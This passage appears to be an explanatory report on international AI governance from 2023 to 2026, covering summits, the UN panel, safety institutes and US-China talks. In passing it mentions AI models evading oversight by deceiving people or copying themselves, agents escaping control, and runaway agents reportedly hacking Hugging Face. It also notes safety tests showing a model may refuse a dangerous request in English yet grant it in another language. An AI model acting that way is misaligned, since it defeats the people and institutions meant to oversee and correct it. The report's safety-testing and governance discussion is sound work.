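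Fifteen of the G20's 19 countries, and the EU, accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, less than eight weeks after New Delhi. The other four, Russia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico, did not attend. One of them may have resisted stronger wording in the G20 text, but the simpler explanation for the difference is that British officials spent months preparing a summit about frontier AI alone and chose whom to invite.

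The participants agreed on modest follow-up: to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies that "may differ based on national circumstances", to support a network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The commitments were low in obligation and only slightly higher in precision, and they gave nobody the power to check compliance.

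On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies might work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and India, two of the countries whose presence had made the first day remarkable, are not on the list, so they were not part of the summit's most practical conversation.

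### The Global Partnership on AI

The last of the year's forums was the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had helped found in 2020 to connect AI research with policy. Ministers from its 29 members, including the United States, India and the EU but not China, met in New Delhi in December. Their declaration listed the risks of misinformation, unemployment, unfairness, and threats to privacy, intellectual property, human rights and democracy, but did not include catastrophic harm among them. The ministers also added sustainable agriculture to the partnership's themes and supported wider membership, particularly among developing countries. India, the host, was pursuing much the same aims as in the G20.

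### Who belonged to what

Only the G20 and Bletchley had the United States, China, India and the EU all at the table as governments.

| Forum in 2023 | United States | China | India | EU | Main focus | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, July | Yes | Yes | No | No | Peace and security | None; no agreed text |
| BRICS study group, August | No | Yes | Yes | No | Development and standards | None; a plan for joint study |
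| G20 in New Delhi, September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Development and growth | Political declaration |
| China's initiative, October | No | Yes, as author | No | No | Development and trade in technology | None; one government's proposal |
| UN advisory body, October | Experts only | Experts only | Experts only | Experts only | Development and inclusion | None; advice |
| G7 code, October | Yes | No | No | Yes | Frontier risk | Voluntary code for companies |
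| Bletchley, November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier risk | Political declaration |
| Global Partnership on AI, December | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Research and development | Political declaration |

A rough division of labour had emerged among the forums by the end of the year. Governments dealt most directly with frontier risk at Bletchley and in the G7. Rich countries convened both, and the leading AI companies had a large role in them. Governments dealt with development in the G20, BRICS and the UN, where poorer countries have more say. Trade had no forum of its own, although China's complaint about technological barriers was really about trade.

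The division was never complete. At Bletchley, participants welcomed efforts to help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity, and China's initiative includes a passage on testing. But each group's specific proposals were about its main subject. The G7 listed dangers but made no similar list on sharing, and BRICS did not name the dangers in its plan.

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none of the seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives examined by the UN's advisory body. The seven were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's 2023 statement, the Bletchley Declaration and a ministerial text from the next summit, in Seoul. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific. All 29 countries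 in the group of Western European and similar states had joined at least one.

Only the seven G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them. That result was inevitable, because the sample included a G7 statement that no other country could have signed. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it depends on the counting rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union, according to its slide presentation. It also left out UN texts, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. So the 118 countries had taken part in some AI diplomacy, but not in writing the texts that the leading AI countries treated as their main ones. Nine of the 118 ranked among the top 60 countries in AI,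 according to the same presentation.

### Small groups or universal ones

Small groups can work faster. The G7 published a code just over five months after announcing its process. At the UN, more than two and a half years passed between the advisory body's first meeting and the first session of the dialogue it recommended, and by then the models that had worried governments in 2023 were obsolete.

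The other advantage of a small group is that it can include only the countries that matter most for frontier AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between those two would cover most frontier development. But this argument doesn't favour the G7, which excludes China and includes Italy and Canada. Governments formed the G7 around shared politics and wealth, long before AI was a diplomatic concern.

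Universal forums have a better claim to legitimacy, because AI affects people whose governments had no part in building it. Their rules can also cover more countries. The UN advisers argued that rules need to cover the whole world to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights, and to detect incidents that begin in one country and do harm in another. Guterres had told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world and leave little trace. A rule that only the countries with leading laboratories follow does not bind someone who runs a copied model elsewhere.

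Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues write that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that represents all governments equally will therefore tend to spend its time on access and skills. These are reasonable priorities for a country without reliable electricity. But they make such a forum unlikely to write the first good rules on frontier models, though it might still be able to spread them.

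### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, 2024 to 2026

The Bletchley participants met again, as promised, at a second summit that South Korea and Britain held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The ten governments and the EU that had formed the smaller group at Bletchley agreed at leaders' level to connect their AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. Companies made their own safety pledges. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards. China took part but did not sign. The ministers mentioned models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

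The Seoul ministers intended to develop the thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The thresholds would have given later agreements something definite to refer to. But the French government, which co-hosted the summit with India, renamed it the AI Action Summit and broadened it to cover jobs, culture, the environment and investment. The summit's final statement concerned "inclusive and sustainable" AI and contained no thresholds.

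About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, India and the EU. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, declined. The United States objected to the whole direction of international AI governance. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

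India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and the United States and China both endorsed the final declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. Later endorsements raised the total to 91, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia. The declaration groups its aims under seven pillars, including access to AI resources, trusted systems, science and economic growth, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

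The United States came back because the declaration required very little of it. The text contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as one for pooling research capabilities. The signatories also affirmed respect for national sovereignty, which the United States would promote at the G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill seven months later. More countries can agree on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" than on what could go catastrophically wrong. The declaration has three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, but its statement about danger is much weaker.

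Companies made a separate set of voluntary commitments in New Delhi, where India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on computer chip supply chains. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the alliance as an effort to counter China's AI. India also belonged to BRICS, so it was working on AI with both the United States and China. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host one in 2028.

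### The safety report and the network of institutes

Bletchley's most durable results are technical. After the summit, British ministers told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around 100 experts contribute to each full edition, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and by international organisations. The report does not recommend policies. The United States withheld its support from the second edition.

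The report gives governments a common reference on the science, which they lacked in 2023. They still have to decide how much risk to accept and what to do about it. The report's value depends on what companies choose to share, because its writers have no right to inspect unreleased models.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced one the same week. After the agreement in Seoul, ten members formed an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations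 driven forward* presents the change as a response to evolving priorities. The change also fits the American government's dislike of the word "safety". The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

The network has continued to work on how to test AI systems under its new name. In one joint exercise, members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in another language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. In a third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity.

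At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members presented their first guidance on best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. Any serious agreement depends on this work, because if two institutes measure the same model differently, their governments cannot tell whether it has crossed a danger threshold. The guidance is not itself an agreement, and no member has to act on a bad result.

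Even the strongest institute, Britain's, relies on companies to give it models voluntarily, because it cannot legally compel them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but also says the institute's early access has been under threat.

### The G7, BRICS and China since 2023

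The G7's code still exists, but it has lost the leaders' attention. Officials updated the reporting system for companies in May 2026. At the Évian summit in France that June, the leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and issued a call to protect children online. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The Global Partnership on AI merged its work with the OECD's in 2024 and continues there.

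It is unclear what the BRICS study group has produced. BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in 2025 that gave the UN the central role. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the enlarged group met there in September 2026 and recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. The G20 leaders had opened their own AI paragraph with similar language in the same city three years earlier.

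China has gone further than BRICS as a whole. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. China describes it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. The organization gives China's 2023 initiative its own institution outside the UN, although the initiative's original text had supported creating one through UN talks. The United States has expanded Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories, including the EU, after a meeting in Washington in June 2026. Each power now has a group for the trade and development side of AI, and neither group's main purpose is frontier safety.

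### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN advisory body finished its work in 2024, and governments acted on two of its recommendations. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, and committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both in 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions and first met in New York in March 2026. It is the closest yet to the body Ursula von der Leyen proposed to the G20 in 2023. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, so the same scientist now leads the main expert reports of both the summit series and the UN.

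In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the panel observed that the ability of AI agents to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It argued that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. Bengio went further, saying in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, whether on their own or in the hands of malicious users. The UN's own experts were now discussing catastrophic risks, which had previously been mainly a subject for Bletchley and the G7.

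The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence. Avoiding this is harder for the UN panel than for the International AI Safety Report, because the panel has to keep the confidence of nearly 200 governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He thinks institutions that fail to balance the two lose authority.

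The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could attend, but not all did. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the figure at more than 170. On either count, many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the earlier initiatives must have been there. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

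Tanner and colleagues summarise a later private discussion whose unnamed participants disagreed about how much Geneva had achieved. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the debate abstract and the next steps unclear. The co-chairs of the dialogue acknowledged in September that governments still differed over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

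The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a more demanding task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must also hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session of the dialogue.

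## What came of talks between pairs of governments

Two governments negotiating alone only have to satisfy each other, while a summit has to find wording that 20 or 100 governments can all accept. The United States and China matter most for frontier AI. Their officials have held two publicly known rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed it at several meetings, and most of what outsiders know about those meetings comes from what each government chose to publish or tell reporters afterwards.

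### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after China had taken part in the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. A two-sentence item from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), says only that they agreed to establish government talks on AI. China's fuller account listed AI among subjects for cooperation, along with drug control and military contacts, and did not mention risk either.

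The difference mattered because talks "on AI" can cover any AI issue, and no joint text settled what the two governments had agreed to discuss. An American official could say that China had agreed to discuss the safety of advanced models and treat a complaint about chip sales as off topic. A Chinese official could open with chip sales and cite China's account, which set no limits on the subject. China probably left out the risks because it wanted broader talks, not because it doubted that the risks were real. It had just accepted much stronger language about danger at Bletchley.

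Chip exports were already a source of tension. The US Commerce Department had first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so the American company Nvidia slowed the connections and sold modified versions, the A800 and H800, to China. On 17 October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside meeting, the department closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed and judging chips by their computing power and their computing power per unit of area. It also required licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, even if they took delivery elsewhere. The new rules took effect two days after the leaders met.

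Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". According to the Chinese account, Xi called such measures an attempt to contain China's development. The American position was consistent, because a government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous has reason both to talk to its main rival and to deny that rival the hardware. But the United States was asking China to help manage the risks of AI while trying to slow China's progress in it, and Chinese officials could easily suspect that safety proposals had the same purpose as the chip rules.

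### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments took six months to arrange a meeting, which was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

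Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Each government chose people to suit what it thought the talks were for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China seemed to regard them as another way to stabilise relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two accounts of Woodside had differed in the same way.

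The United States and China published separate summaries of their talks and issued no joint text. The Americans said that the delegations had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side announced a date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office.

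The one specific result came at the presidents' last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, so it is much better supported than the line about risk in the American account of Woodside. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

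The promise covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might warn a president of an incoming attack or recommend a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide may depend heavily on that software. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word. The promise probably required little concession from either side, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results of the two governments' talks modest. However, Asia Society still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when it previewed the 2026 talks.

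### How the channel lapsed and came back

The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it both ended with the Biden administration. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. The channel had no treaty, office or fixed schedule, so the new administration did not have to formally cancel it.

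In 2025 the two governments' dealings on AI were mainly about chips. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it allowed them again. In December it said it would license the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The president could now trade a restriction that Biden's officials had defended on national security grounds.

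Anthropic's new model, Mythos, revived the talks by alarming officials in both capitals. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, they quietly explored an emergency channel for AI. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China on other subjects.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit to start government talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on AI. Chips got more attention at the time. According to Fudan University, Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, was not on the White House's list of business leaders for the trip but boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska, and observers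 looked for signs of a deal on export controls.

### The September agreement

The talks that followed moved to economic officials. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade relations with Washington, at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

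This arrangement has some advantages. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can speak for their presidents more credibly than the officials who went to Geneva, and the trade talks take place regularly whatever happens with AI. But AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and soybeans, so a dispute over either could delay the AI discussions.

Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said the Chinese were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In 2023 the Americans had been the ones who insisted on discussing risk.

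Bessent gave the fullest account of the New York session in a television interview. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that, according to Bessent, he and his counterpart He agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped the two governments would develop protocols on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Bessent also said that runaway agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he blamed OpenAI's management.

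Trump sounded much less keen. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). Fortune reported the same day that officials were discussing guardrails while the president publicly rejected them (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

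When the visit ended, each government published a list of results, and this time the two lists nearly matched. The American list, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same promises as the seventh of its eight items, but uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in November".

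"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not refer to any level of ability. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's own list contradicts this, or at least shows that China did not feel obliged to use the term in English. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but Triolo had expected the two governments to start by settling basic terms, and they did not publicly settle even the name of the subject.

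The two texts are still good evidence that both governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, because they describe the agreement in nearly the same words, but they provide little evidence of what the channel does. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

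Some commentators compared it to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963 with a memorandum whose annex specified the cable route and the teleprinters. An annex for AI would have to deal with harder questions. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might not know for weeks, and an early warning could expose the company to blame or reveal what its unreleased models can do. A channel is most useful if the two sides have decided beforehand what they will report in such cases.

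Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no major breakthrough. Asked whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would continue them but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

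### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the most ambitious item that either side had mentioned in public, because testing before release could let a government stop a dangerous model in time.

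The public results were more limited. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. He said that they had talked about superintelligence but not about what it meant. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that on the same trip Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

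These positions are compatible, at least in principle. A president can oppose worldwide rules and still want an understanding with his one serious competitor, and a deal between two governments might appeal to him because it leaves the others out. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a shared safety test to a promise to talk by phone. Trump had not wanted any guardrails in September, so his change of language suggests some movement, but without a text it is impossible to say towards what.

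The next day Bessent made the most specific claim, telling the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

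The first version would be a remarkable promise, given that both countries' armed forces are investing in autonomous weapons. It would prohibit a drone that picks its own target and perhaps a defence system that shoots down missiles faster than a person can react. The other versions would allow both as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used about nuclear weapons in Lima, because it could describe someone who approves a list of targets without reading it.

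Bessent's interview is the only known source for this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how it would work. China's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, since China has used similar language about AI in general since 2023. Bessent travelled with Trump and probably did not invent the exchange, but he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success and called the agreement one of its major achievements. The safest reading is that the presidents said something to each other about humans and military AI, and that the scope of any agreement is unknown.

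The dialogue is known to have met once, in New York on 20 September, a few days before the presidents formally announced it. Both governments had promised another meeting in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen in about two months, so they may have met there without an announcement. On 24 November, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. By 6 December there appeared to be no public account of a second session. The article proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had said he expected from Shenzhen.

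### Chips and the price of talking

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits included chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had been an obvious way around the ban on buying chips.

On 6 November He Lifeng had already told Bessent and the US trade representative of his government's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). A few days later an editorial in China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper, accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) gives the argument in Chinese). Bessent answered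 that cooperation on AI and the export restrictions were unrelated. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and export controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle. So far China has objected to the controls without making their removal a condition of talks. Xi came to Woodside a month after the October 2023 rules, Chinese officials went to Geneva and protested there, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the latest restrictions.

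The controls may still limit what the talks can achieve. A Chinese laboratory that explains how it tests its models also reveals something about how good they are, and the American government could use that to decide which chips to restrict next. American companies, too, would not want to show a competitor how they draw out a model's full abilities. Exchanging general methods is safer than exchanging results, but less useful.

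It is also doubtful how much the United States could gain by offering China chips. Bessent said that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. Stan had observed something similar in September, when licensed chips were still not selling. Offering more H200s would therefore probably gain Washington little. Offering better chips might gain more, but Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" against it.

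### India and Britain

The United States also made promises on AI to two friendlier governments in 2023. In a joint statement with Narendra Modi during his visit to Washington in June, Biden promised cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI. The two leaders wanted to train workers, promote business and reduce discrimination and bias. They set up a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies, a very small amount for two large fields. They placed the work under an existing initiative on critical and emerging technology run by their national security advisers.

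The US-India initiative did not address catastrophic risk. When Trump and Modi met in February 2025, they replaced it with a new one called TRUST and planned a roadmap for building AI infrastructure. The partnership had always been mainly about industry, so it survived the change of president more easily than the talks with China did. India continued this industrial cooperation a year later by joining the chip supply alliance Pax Silica.

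The Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership that Biden and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced on 8 June 2023, led to more work on AI safety. In it, the two leaders promised closer cooperation on the safe development of AI, and Biden backed Sunak's plan for the summit later held at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 ministers from the two countries signed a memorandum under which their new AI safety institutes would develop common tests, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model.

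The institutes went further late in 2024, when they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They published the results, so readers don't have to rely on either government's description of a meeting to see that this promise led to something. It helped that the two countries were allies, the companies were willing, and the institutes had technical staff with a definite job.

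Trade disputes disrupted even this relationship. In September 2025 Trump and Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, signed a technology agreement that covered AI and provided for the two institutes to keep working together. That December the United States suspended work on the agreement because it was dissatisfied with the wider trade talks.

### What the published accounts prove

| Meeting | Promise on AI | Written record | Known follow-up |
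|---|---|---|---|
| US and Britain, June 2023 | Cooperation on safe development | Joint declaration | Memorandum between institutes in 2024; joint tests of two models |
| US and India, June 2023 | Cooperation on trustworthy AI, skills and business | Joint statement | Small grants; a new technology initiative in 2025 |
| US and China, Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks | Separate accounts; only the American one ties the talks to risk | One meeting, in Geneva in May 2024 |
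| US and China, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Separate accounts with the same promise | None known |
| US and China, Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks | No signed text | A session in New York in September 2026 |
| US and China, Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists that nearly match | No public account of the November session or of how the channel works |
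| US and China, Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | None known for the military promise, only Bessent's interview | None known |

A readout is evidence of an agreement when the other government publishes the same thing. Governments that distrust each other rarely coordinate a false account, so the Lima sentence and the September dialogue are well established. A claim that only one side makes needs more care, because the other government may have rejected it, or may have accepted it in the meeting and preferred not to say so at home. Only the American side reported the line about risk at Woodside and the military agreement Bessent described. Bessent's claim is the weaker of the two because he made it in an interview, where nobody had negotiated the wording.

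Matching readouts from two governments do not show that anyone acted on them. The White House and the Chinese government both announced the incident channel, but their lists do not show whether officials on each side have exchanged telephone numbers. It would help to have the name of an official in charge, a published definition of an incident, or a report that somebody had sent a test message.

More may have happened than has been reported. Governments often keep such contacts quiet because publicity makes it harder to admit a problem. If an American laboratory lost control of a model and the US government warned China in time, neither government would have much reason to announce it. The next chance to learn more is the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

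## How outside monitors scored the 2023 commitment

Raina and Batra, working with the G20 Research Group in Toronto, assessed how 20 members acted on the New Delhi AI commitment and gave each the top score of +1. Their final report, published in November 2024, covers actions from 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. The average of +1.00, or 100%, was the only perfect result among the nine New Delhi commitments the group checked. They did not yet score the African Union, a new member.

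The analysts set out to measure something much more limited than the G20's overall success on AI, so the high score in the table of results does not mean that the G20 had largely succeeded within a year.

### From a sentence to a score

The group has scored G20 summits since 2009, using a method that its sister project on the G7 developed in the 1990s. Its analysts rely on public documents and news reports, and they invite corrections. They first count the commitments in a declaration, which they define as statements in which the leaders bind themselves politically to future action. They found 290 in the New Delhi text. *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026), by the group's director, lists only 242 for the same summit, perhaps partly because it includes only core commitments on gender.

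Deciding what counts as a commitment takes some judgement. The Global Governance Program's latest rules, the *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), list "promote" among the verbs that only sometimes make a statement a commitment. The AI sentence probably qualified because the leaders wrote that they "will" work together, a word the group treats as strong.

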